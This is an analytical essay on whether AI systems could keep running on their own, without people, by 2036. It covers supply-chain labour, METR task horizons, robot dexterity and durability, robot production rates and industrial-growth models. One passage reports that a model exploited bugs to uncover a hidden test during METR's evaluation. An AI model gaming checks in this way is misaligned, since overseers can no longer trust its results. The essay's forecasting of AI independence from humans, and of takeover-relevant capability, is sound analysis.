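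The study is best known for estimating that AI would need more than a century to overcome the hardware problems on its own. Yamakawa based this estimate on ChatGPT's answers. He asked it to suggest what AI would need, added his own knowledge, and then had it rate the difficulty of each item from 1 to 5, where 5 means that a solution may take over a hundred years. He assigned years to the levels only after the first experiment, so the original rating was a general impression of difficulty that he later converted into time.

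He repeated the exercise with several chatbots. In four of the five runs, the chatbot rated everything harder without human help, and hardest in space. For AI working alone on Earth, two of these runs gave estimates of a century or more for many items, and the other two gave several decades to a century for almost everything. In the fifth run, Google's Gemini rated most tasks easiest for AI alone in space, where it estimated they might take a few decades. Gemini had given the opposite ranking in the previous run.

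Yamakawa says it is hard to call such predictions highly credible, although he adds that human forecasts can also lack clear reasoning. Agreement between the four runs is weak support for the prediction because chatbots learn from much the same writing. In the first run, the model's training data also ended in September 2021. The predicted century should therefore not be used in a forecast for 2036. The list is more useful as a reminder of jobs that are easy to overlook, such as keeping animals and bad weather out of the equipment, though it also includes three kinds of ethical reasoning that are unnecessary for practical work such as repairing a transformer.

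### Where does the chain end?

In the debate with Cotra and Lee, Collier raised a problem with any such list. She said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. She also doubted that anyone had much incentive to automate production of all the thousands of components further up the supply chain. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do much of this work, but her answer depends on such robots being developed.

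The supply chain loops back on itself. A chip factory needs vacuum pumps, the pumps need rubber seals, the seals need chemicals from a refinery, and the refinery needs pumps. An AI population would therefore need some version of most heavy industries, though not all of their current output. It could do without industries that serve only people, such as hairdressing and primary schools.

The amount of work is finite even though the supply chain loops. Suppose that the makers of AI hardware pass on 60 cents of every dollar to their suppliers, who pass on 60% of that to theirs, and so on. All the sales along the chain add up to 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or $2.50. Each firm keeps the part that it doesn't pass on, and those parts add up to the original dollar. We can therefore estimate the number of workers roughly by dividing the world's yearly spending on running and supplying AI by the average value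 each worker in the chain adds in a year. If spending were $1 trillion and each worker added $50,000, the chain would need about 20 million people.

Those inputs are only illustrative, but they show why it is reasonable for Cotra to guess that AI now needs tens of millions of people. Nobody has published the full map Cotra asks for, which would show how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain an AI population of a given size.

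Dividing up the money counts the people whom spending on AI pays for, which isn't the same as the people needed to keep AI running. The chips would keep running without the salespeople and, for a while, without the builders working on extra data centres. But a refinery that sends 1% of its output to the chip industry can't run with 1% of its staff. The calculation also gives the only technician who understands a machine the same weight as anyone else on the same pay.

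A better count would start with the posts at each site in the chain that somebody must fill at all times. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes about 4.2 people who each work 40 hours. If the chain had 200,000 essential sites (an invented number) with ten such posts each, it would need 8.4 million people, not counting anyone who works only by day. Finding the real number of sites would take a survey of suppliers, and they often don't know who supplies them.

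Research on other disasters suggests a way to estimate whether AI could keep running without people. In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) asks whether the United States could feed itself without trade if every crop died. Feeding everyone on bacteria grown on natural gas would take about 16% of the country's yearly gas production, 6% of its electricity and roughly $530 billion of production facilities. He then compares the time needed to build those facilities with how long stored food would last, which is 21 to 22 months for crops if the disaster came in September. A similar estimate for AI could start with a fixed number of running copies, list the chips, power and spare parts they use each year, and compare the stocks with the time needed to restart each industry. However, Richards assumes that industry and its workers are still there, and an estimate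 for AI would have to leave both out.

Anyone counting these workers would also have to decide whether to include the farmer who feeds the fab technician. As long as AI needs the technician, it needs the farmer, along with the people who provide housing and medical care for them both. The total might therefore fall slowly for years and then drop sharply once the last technicians were no longer necessary. Lee's point about scattered jobs applies to those last few. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential and its robots can do 99% of the work, somebody still has to be there to do the other 1%.

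## Whether machines could take over that work

A robot could replace the person at that Chilean mine only if AI could work out what needed doing and the robot could physically do it. The number of robots is a separate matter, so we can assume for now that AI would have an unlimited supply of any existing robot model.

### How long a task AI can complete

An AI agent is an AI model that acts as well as answers, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing whatever goes wrong. The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

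P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time.

A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can do 12 hours of work in any job, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

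Progress on these tasks has been faster than Cotra expected. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and she guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her guess was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

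These numbers have become imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the set contained few very long tasks, people had often guessed how long those would take, and the best models were solving nearly everything else. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The November update includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that the human completion times for the new set are mostly estimates too.

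*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis on LessWrong (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested how much the human times matter. If they were wrong by as much as one tester typically differs from another, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes the trend more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate.

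Even so, a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

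Cheating by models makes the measurements less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model exploited bugs, for instance to uncover a hidden test. An agent that passed inspections without making the repairs would be poorly suited to maintaining a power station.

### From tests to real work

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also found that leading systems had trouble reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. AI with those weaknesses could not have looked after a power station by itself for long, because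 small errors would have accumulated.

Half an hour seems to contradict METR's estimate of 12 hours from the same month. The two figures differ partly because "reliably" is a stricter standard than "half the time". If *k* were 1, an agent that finished 40-hour tasks half the time would finish 10-hour tasks 80% of the time, and it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR has not measured horizons at 99%, which would require many more very short tasks. Machinery that has to run for decades needs at least 99% reliability, though an agent that notices its own failures can try again.

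Since then, agents have also improved at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work, such as 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them.

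Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's percentages, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours representing the two ranges, gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to two and a quarter hours and an 80% horizon that grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are not much to fit a curve to, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. But if the pattern is real, agents can finish more of the hard tasks without having become much more dependable on easy ones, which matters because a caretaker needs to be dependable.

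The investor and author Ramez Naam makes a similar case against the benchmarks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. After allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, Naam puts the real 80% horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 inside OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. That would take about two years at one doubling every 3.6 months, or about eleven years at one every 19 months, the pace of the rough fit for 80% success. A small change in OpenAI's percentages would alter the eleven-year figure a lot, but the time needed still depends heavily on which trend continues.

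AI is weakest at work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. However, the newest models came "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

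Maintenance may suit AI better than this suggests. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. This needs a quick and clear way to tell success from failure. It is easy to check whether a repaired pump runs, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was right. Some maintenance decisions are also hard to judge, such as which of two ageing transformers to replace first. Cotra's definition also requires AI to find new energy sources and materials as the old ones run out, which is much closer to research than to repair.

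AI could close the remaining gap faster if it speeds up its own development. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded on 5 November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, with roughly 80% of the speed-up coming from the use of AI. METR warned that the index behind this estimate measures easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders largely have to trust the company.

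Cotra now sounds more alarmed than she did in January. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". By "naively", she means that a simple reading of the evidence would imply this. But planning a mine's maintenance requires much less than extreme superintelligence, and the claim allows ten years for AI to become capable of it. Lee, whose doubts are mostly about robots, has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within that time.

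### Bad brains or bad bodies?

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra points out that manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful yet. She leans towards blaming their software rather than their bodies, and thinks software was also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. If she is right, a software update could turn existing robots into capable workers. Lee thinks today's robot bodies fall well short of human ones, so better software would help less.

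We can tell the two explanations apart by having a skilled person operate the robot by remote control. If the person can do the job through the robot's hands, the body is good enough and the problem is the software. People have folded laundry and cooked simple meals this way using cheap two-fingered grippers, which supports Cotra's view for household chores. It is weaker evidence about fiddly industrial work, such as joining optical fibres in a crawl space.

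### Hands and touch

Lee notes that dancing, which is hard for many people, is fairly easy for robots because it is mostly physics. Picking something up without crushing it is harder, because the robot has to apply exactly the right force. A human hand does this with thousands of touch receptors and many joints that move independently.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has made the best-known argument that robots will not soon learn such skills. Collier summarises the problem as a lack of data. Language models learned from text that people had written, but nobody has a comparable record of what fingers feel. A video of a mechanic loosening a rusted bolt shows how the hand moves, but not how hard it pushes or the slight give the mechanic feels when the thread is about to strip. Brooks doubts that engineers have the sensors to record this.

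Collier reports the reply that robots can sense things differently. A self-driving car's cameras can't do everything the human eye does, but lidar and radar, which measure distance with light and radio waves, make up for some of the difference. A robot could likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared. This seems right for jobs where the missing information is simple. For example, a wrench that measures torque can detect that a bolt is tight without any sense of touch. But somebody would still have to collect training data from the new sensors, which was easier for cars because millions of people were already driving them on ordinary roads. Lee suggests redesigning machines with bigger knobs to make up for robots' poor hands. A new chip factory could be built that way, but existing power lines and refineries were not.

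Results from 2025 partly support both sides. In November, the American company Physical Intelligence reported that robot arms running its software had made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The company had trained them on human demonstrations and corrections, then on the robots' own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, learning from those attempts more than doubled the robots' output and roughly halved their failure rate. The company ran these tests itself, on tasks it had trained the robots to do.

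The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition run by academics, gave a less encouraging result. The winning system scored 26% on 50 long household tasks in a simulated home, even with partial credit for unfinished work. The simulation leaves out most of what makes touch difficult, so the low score points to the software as the problem, which supports Cotra's diagnosis. It also shows that the software still needed much improvement in 2025. Newer robots may do considerably better.

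### Endurance and repair

Even a robot with excellent hands would need to be durable. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for 10 to 30 years in a wide range of conditions, with a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. He says nobody will buy a robot if a motor in its elbow wears out every week and it has to go back to the factory.

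Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, has published one of the longest records from a real factory. Over about eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, its robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in some 1,250 hours of running time. The company aimed to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift. It reported that the forearm broke down more than any other part, because it packs many joints and cables into a small space. The hardware lasted far longer than Lee's prototype, though on a single repetitive task, but its weak point was close to the hand, where he expected trouble.

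Customer demand affects how many such robots exist by 2036, but an AI population on its own would only need its robots to do more work than it took to keep them running. Suppose a robot works for five days between breakdowns. If another robot can repair it in half a day, including the labour that goes into the spare parts, 90% of its work is left over. If the repair takes five days of robot labour, nothing is left over. Frequent breakdowns are tolerable if repairs take little labour, so robots designed to repair one another might get by with parts that no human customer would accept. Lee says that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could constantly repair or replace them, but he doesn't expect this to work at the scale he thinks necessary.

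Lee also has a more basic doubt, that steel and plastic may never match the ability of our cells to repair themselves. A cut finger heals while its owner goes on working. He compares the problem with flight: aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build something that lands on a branch with a bird's energy efficiency. But aeroplanes are useful without that ability. Similarly, AI needs power stations to keep running, whether or not the robots that repair them resemble people. Lee says he isn't sure about this argument, and it is the least persuasive of his reasons.

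### What Waymo and Starship show

Much of Lee's scepticism comes from watching two earlier kinds of robot. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University in Virginia, where small wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects the reasons are the engineering needed to make them reliable, the human labour of maintaining them, and thin profit margins.

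Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent, had a harder technical problem. Lee says its software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and people tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%. Reaching that level meant cutting errors a hundredfold, and the remaining errors occurred in the rarest situations, so engineers had few examples of each to learn from. The technology now basically works, but Waymo will still need years to bring it to most taxis.

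Starship's delivery robots could already do their job, so they are weak evidence about what machines are able to do. Collier points out that the profit motive is also much stronger in a chip factory than in lunch delivery. Lee wonders whether replacing a chip factory's workers would speed it up enough to be hugely profitable. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more factories, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make.

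Waymo is better evidence for Lee. If general-purpose robots are now where Waymo's software was a decade ago, the same pace would make them dependable in about 2036, which leaves no time to build and install them. But Waymo also had to be safe around people, which robots wouldn't need to be if everyone were dead. A humanoid that falls over could seriously injure someone standing next to it, but with no one around it would only need repair.

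### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects robots and people to keep working side by side. For most tasks, a simple machine bolted to the floor is already cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, and it can do 90% of the job if a person sets the box of parts next to it. He thinks companies will automate 95 to 99% of each job, hire people for the rest, and then expand the whole operation. If so, nobody may ever pay to automate the last 1%, however capable AI becomes.

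Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will eventually cover that remainder. She expects physical work to follow the same course as mental work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods. Coding, conversation and essay writing came later, at around the same time, because developers had trained models on a very broad range of text. In physical work, she expects progress from factory arms to self-driving cars, and then to robots that can handle unfamiliar jobs. Her comparison depends on having training data as broad for physical work as the internet was for language, which Brooks says is missing.

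A study of data centres in orbit gives a better idea of what the last 1% would consist of. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, works out how robots could maintain a computing cluster in space, where a human visit is extremely expensive. The one-megawatt reference design uses about 200 removable computing cartridges of 5 kilowatts each and would need 393 to 419 standard operations a year. Only about 70 of these would deal with parts that had failed or reached the end of their lives, and the rest would be planned upgrades. All the operations together would take 560 to 700 hours of productive robot work a year, or roughly an hour and a half each.

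Routine swaps like these are easier because engineers can design the cartridge and the robot to fit each other. The hard cases are what Turyshev calls exceptions, operations that still fail after the robot has tried again, changed its tool and called on another robot. The study gives people a role because they can diagnose failures that nobody modelled and adapt tools to damaged connections, such as a bent latch that no longer matches the robot's gripper.

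Turyshev's target is at most one exception per thousand operations, and closer to one per ten thousand for large installations. Under the looser target, a one-megawatt site would have an exception every two and a half years. A gigawatt site, with about 400,000 operations a year, would have about 400 exceptions a year, or more than one a day. The stricter target would reduce this to about 40 a year. In the study's cost cases, occasional visits by people start to make sense at tens of megawatts and a dedicated crew at several hundred megawatts or more, though Turyshev presents these as sensitivity results, not forecasts.

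An AI population might leave some of these faults unrepaired. If each of the 400 exceptions cost the gigawatt site one cartridge, it would lose 2 megawatts a year, or 0.2% of its capacity. Even if each one disabled a whole 100-kilowatt unit, the loss would be 4% a year, which replacements could make up. It may still be worth sending people to make repairs, because lost computing is expensive even where the system could survive without them. The last 1% is therefore much less of a barrier where there are thousands of identical machines, but it remains a serious one where a single transformer feeds the site or one mine supplies most of the pure quartz.

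The orbital design also has two advantages that most of the AI supply chain lacks. Its replacement parts come from Earth, so the robots never have to make anything. Its engineers also plan for robots from the beginning, because otherwise, Turyshev warns, robots may be unable to reach parts that are replaceable in principle. Most of the world's substations, refineries and ships were built for human workers.

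### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Robots that could do all of a fab technician's manual work would still lack the technician's tacit knowledge. Lee thought survivors might take decades to rebuild that knowledge if the industry's whole staff disappeared.

Rebuilding it could take that long because small errors compound. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand manufacturing steps. If each of a thousand steps had an independent 99.9% chance of going right, about 37% of chips would survive them all. At 99% per step, only about one chip in 23,000 would. A newcomer might reach 99% with a textbook, but the rest comes from experience with the particular machines.

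Cotra's first reply is that AI would already have learned this, because companies will train it on fab work for profit while the experts are still there. Fab work seems well suited to such training, since sensors record what each machine did and tests show which chips work. Lee grants that some AI system might by then hold all the information the others need. The reply is weaker for the little-known firms further up the supply chain, where there may be few records and less money to be made. It also assumes that companies will automate unusual repairs as well as routine ones, but Lee expects them to leave the unusual ones to people.

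Her second reply is that AI might become so good at learning that it wouldn't need the experts. Faced with an unfamiliar task, it would study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee's survivors would do this too, but AI could read everything, share each lesson with every copy at once and never retire. But a wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced fab, so if AI had to wait for finished chips, it would get about four rounds of learning a year. Taking measurements along the way and running many experiments in parallel would help it learn faster. Since AI chips last for several years, AI would have time for perhaps twenty rounds before its hardware wore out, provided it kept the power on and the rest of the supply chain working.

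The two replies support each other, because an AI that had already learned most of a fab's work would have less to discover after people disappeared. Together they suggest that tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle than Lee thinks, but only if robots are already doing much of the physical work by then. His question about replacement or partnership therefore matters more for 2036. He would see a rapid rise in cheap, durable humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were mediocre. Cotra would push her dates back if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if machines took over no more of the chip supply chain in the next few years. On present evidence, AI will probably be able to handle the thinking for nearly all of the work by the end of 2036. Robots might be able to carry out all of it by then, including the odd jobs at places where one failure stops everything, but this is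 less likely than not.

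## How fast enough machines could be built

The first robot that can do almost any manual job as well as a person won't make an AI population self-sufficient, because one robot can't run a mine, a refinery and a chip factory. A company can copy software onto thousands of chips in an afternoon, but every robot body needs motors, gears, a battery and a factory to put them together. The longer it takes to build enough robots, the earlier the first capable one has to appear for the claim to come true by 2036.

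### From thousands of robots a year to millions

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Output had been doubling every six months, a pace that would lead to about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend because it began with very few machines and because most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, as the robots can't yet do much useful work. Four-legged robots are a better guide, since companies buy them for inspection and security. Manufacturers made about 81,000 of those in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months. Industrial arms, a much older product, reached 570,000 a year, but their output was doubling only every eight years.

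Growth could be much faster if a robot could replace a manual worker at a fraction of the cost. To estimate how much faster, Denain and Rivière looked at wars, when governments wanted as many machines as industry could make. American fighter aircraft production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the shock of the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year after the shock. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. But some delays remained even with huge government spending. The United States, for example, took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

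Denain and Rivière then imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, when factories might be making 200,000 humanoids a year. If output then grew about as fast as in the wartime cases, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. But those cases don't show whether robot makers could get the factories and parts they would need.

Tesla's plant in Shanghai produced trial cars eight months after construction began, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is achievable in China if money is not a constraint. Western countries usually need two years or more for a new plant, though Ford converted one in Kentucky to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, a small workforce for such an important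 industry.

The most likely shortage is of precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. If robot makers took the world's entire current supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Chinese suppliers are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise production 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

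That estimate assumes fairly simple hands. Tesla's current humanoid, Optimus, has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. If most manufacturers copied that design, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers as the estimate assumes. Denain and Rivière reply that warehouses and light factories don't need such good hands. But an AI population without humans would also have to do the fiddly jobs, so at least some of its robots would need hands that good.

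Allowing for factories and parts, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer suppliers expand aggressively and the factories open on schedule. Anything above 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These ranges assume ordinary human managers and mostly exclude the effect of robots helping to build more robots, which could make later growth much faster.

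### Counting to 100 million

In his debate with Cotra, Lee expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a first working prototype to "100 million or a billion" affordable, easily repaired robots. Cotra thought that an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies (Cotra and Lee did not settle on a number). Suppose it needs 100 million, and that output at the end of 2030 is 7.5 million a year, the middle of the range that Denain and Rivière find plausible. If output then doubles every *T* years, the number of robots built in the next *t* years is

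7.5 million × (*T* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*T*) − 1).

If output doubles every year, the total reaches 100 million after about 3.4 years, in spring 2034. If it doubles every two years, that takes five years, until about the end of 2035. Wear would delay both dates. If a fifth of the robots broke beyond repair each year, the total would reach 100 million in August 2034 in the faster case and November 2036 in the slower one, just before the deadline.

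Going from 200,000 robots a year to 7.5 million in three years means doubling about every seven months, so doubling every year would be a slowdown. But growth usually gets harder with size. By spring 2034, factories would be making about 77 million robots a year, not far short of the number of cars and trucks the world makes now. Making that many would require more than 150 times today's supply of reducers and about 150 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

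The surge could also start later than 2027, follow the same course, and still produce 100 million robots by the end of 2036. If output doubled every year after the first three years, the surge could start as late as about mid-2030. If output doubled every two years instead, it would have to start by the end of 2028.

| Robots needed | Date reached if output doubles yearly | Latest start of surge | Date reached if output doubles every two years | Latest start of surge |
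|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | End of 2031 | Start of 2033 | Early 2032 | Late 2032 |
| 100 million | Spring 2034 | Mid-2030 | End of 2035 | End of 2028 |
| 1 billion | Mid-2037 | Mid-2027 | Early 2042 | Already too late |

If AI needed a billion robots, the claim would therefore be almost out of reach without faster growth, while 10 million could be built with years to spare. The illustrative estimate of 20 million workers in the AI supply chain suggests the smaller number. A robot working round the clock at a person's pace could replace about four people, so 5 million robots might do the same work. But robots may be slower than people, many would be under repair at any time, and Lee's scattered mines and telephone poles would each need robots nearby, even if those robots were seldom used. One hundred million seems a cautious estimate, and fewer might be enough.

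Lee's 10 to 20 years is longer than the six to eight in this example, partly because he starts counting earlier, from a prototype that may be expensive and fragile. Denain and Rivière's surge begins once customers have a good reason to buy robots in bulk. If making the prototype cheap and durable took four years, the example would take 10 to 12 years in total, which is within Lee's range.

### An economy that makes its own machines

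Counting robots leaves out the steel, electricity and machine tools needed to make them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, asks how fast these could all grow together if machines did all the work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the argument in plain language, and his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), contains the calculations. An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once machines build the machines that build more machines.

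Binder's method relies on input-output tables, in which the American government lists what every industry buys from every other. The tables show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other government data show how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out. Write *x* for the yearly output of every industry. Some of it, *Ax*, goes into making other products, and some, *Dx*, replaces worn-out equipment. If people consume nothing, industry can use the rest as new equipment. For every industry to grow at the same rate *g*, that new equipment must come to *gKx*, where *K* describes the equipment needed per unit of yearly output. So

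*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible growth rate, *g*, in such an economy. The doubling time at that rate is about 0.69 divided by *g*.

A toy economy with two industries, a steel mill and a machine shop, shows how this works. A machine in the mill makes ten tonnes of steel a year, and a machine in the shop turns ten tonnes of steel a year into one new machine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. The economy grows fastest with half its machines in each industry. If it starts with 100 machines, 50 make enough steel in a year for the other 50 to build 50 new machines, while ten wear out. That brings the total to 140, and if the split stays even, the number of machines doubles about every two years.

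The same 100 machines multiply much more slowly if 90 of them are in the mill and nobody can move them. In the first year, the shop's ten machines make only ten more, just enough to replace those that wear out, and most of the steel goes unused. If all the new machines go to the shop, it can make 19 in the second year and 36 in the third. The two industries are then roughly in balance, but the economy has only 134 machines. The total passes 200 shortly after the fourth year and 400 about two years later.

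Binder's calculation does this for 398 industries, using American production methods from 2017. At factories' current operating hours, an economy with free labour would double in 1.1 years. Including the cost of the robots and computers that do the work raises this to 1.2 years, assuming a robot body costs $30,000. If the robots and computers cost ten times as much, it rises to 2.1 years. Robots could also work through the night, so the next table starts from factories that run day and night, with pauses for maintenance, and adds one complication at a time.

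| Added to the calculation | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 10 to 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months |
| Some output going to people | 26 months |

The delays in the table average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. They matter because an economy that doubles every year loses a lot of growth while materials sit in an unfinished factory. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the effect with a single industry. Let *k* be the rate at which its machines make more machines, and *L* the wait before a new machine starts work. Then

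*g* = *k*e^(−*gL*).

If the industry would double in a year with no delay, a six-month wait stretches that to about 16 months. Making the machines twice as productive would then cut the doubling time to about nine months, compared with six months without the wait. As machines improve, the wait makes up a growing share of the doubling time.

Binder also considers what would happen if production no longer had to suit people. Automated firms could do without offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. They could also bring back methods from as early as 1947 that used more labour but less machinery, because labour would now be cheap. He estimates that changes like these would give a doubling time of four to eight months without any new technology. This estimate is less certain than the one-year figure because it involves more guesses, such as how far firms could cut costs by building equipment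 that wears out sooner.

Fuel, by contrast, would slow growth. Binder estimates that the world doesn't have enough oil to build much more than one additional copy of its present buildings and equipment. At the costs he expects in 2030, an economy powered by solar panels and batteries would double in about 18 months, not counting delays. This slower solar figure matters more for an AI population's long-term future, though oil might not run short by 2036.

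### The first doubling takes longest

Like the unbalanced toy economy, today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few of the machines that make other machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly American industry could change what it makes without lowering anyone's standard of living. He uses energy output as the best single measure of size because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of equipment to build.

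If factories ran day and night, energy output would double in 2.4 years, or about four with realistic construction delays. The next doubling would take about two years. Robots would multiply faster than power stations, passing 20 million around the fourth year and reaching hundreds of millions by the eighth. In the 100-million example, yearly doubling would give about 335 million robots by the end of 2035, eight years after the surge began. Binder works from what industries buy, while Denain and Rivière work from factories and parts, so the similar totals give both estimates a little support. However, his eight years start with every job already automated, and theirs start with human workers building the robots.

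An AI population wouldn't need to wait for energy output to double before it could be self-sufficient. After the sudden deaths in Cotra's test, the machines could use the electricity that had gone to homes, shops and offices, and the steel that had gone into family cars. In Binder's model, little of this can be redirected because people's consumption stays at its present level. His four-year figure is the time a growing economy would need to double its energy output while people were still using their share.

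### People directed by AI, then robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar offer an estimate to compare with Binder's in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect growth to start with people working under AI direction, much as in Cotra's weaker milestone. They estimate that AI direction could double each worker's output, better-run firms could triple output on top of that, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. They round the combined effect to a tenfold increase in physical output.

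The tenfold estimate looks too high for the first few years. It comes from multiplying three rough guesses, and it assumes that labour is the main limit on production. A well-directed crew can waste less time and keep a furnace running all night, but it can't get ten times as much steel from the furnace. In Binder's model, labour is unlimited from the beginning, yet energy output still takes about four years to double. AI-directed labour is better seen as a way to build the first robot factories sooner.

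In the next stage, AI controls robots instead of people, and the robots build more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time of about a year, although the world's stock of robots last took six years to double. One of their two methods starts from American factories, which produce about half as much value in a year as their equipment is worth, so equipment that made only more equipment would double in about two years. They think much smarter management could make this two to four times faster.

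Their other calculation begins with a robot that costs $100,000. Working day and night at the pace of a highly productive person, it would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But robot makers would also have to build new factories, and rushing those would be expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then cut it to about a year because a robot's price includes wages for designers and managers, which robot makers would no longer have to pay.

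Davidson and Hadshar's agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, because their estimates are best treated as two versions of one argument. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method based on factory equipment, and Davidson commented on Binder's series. Both estimates also assume that machines can do all the work.

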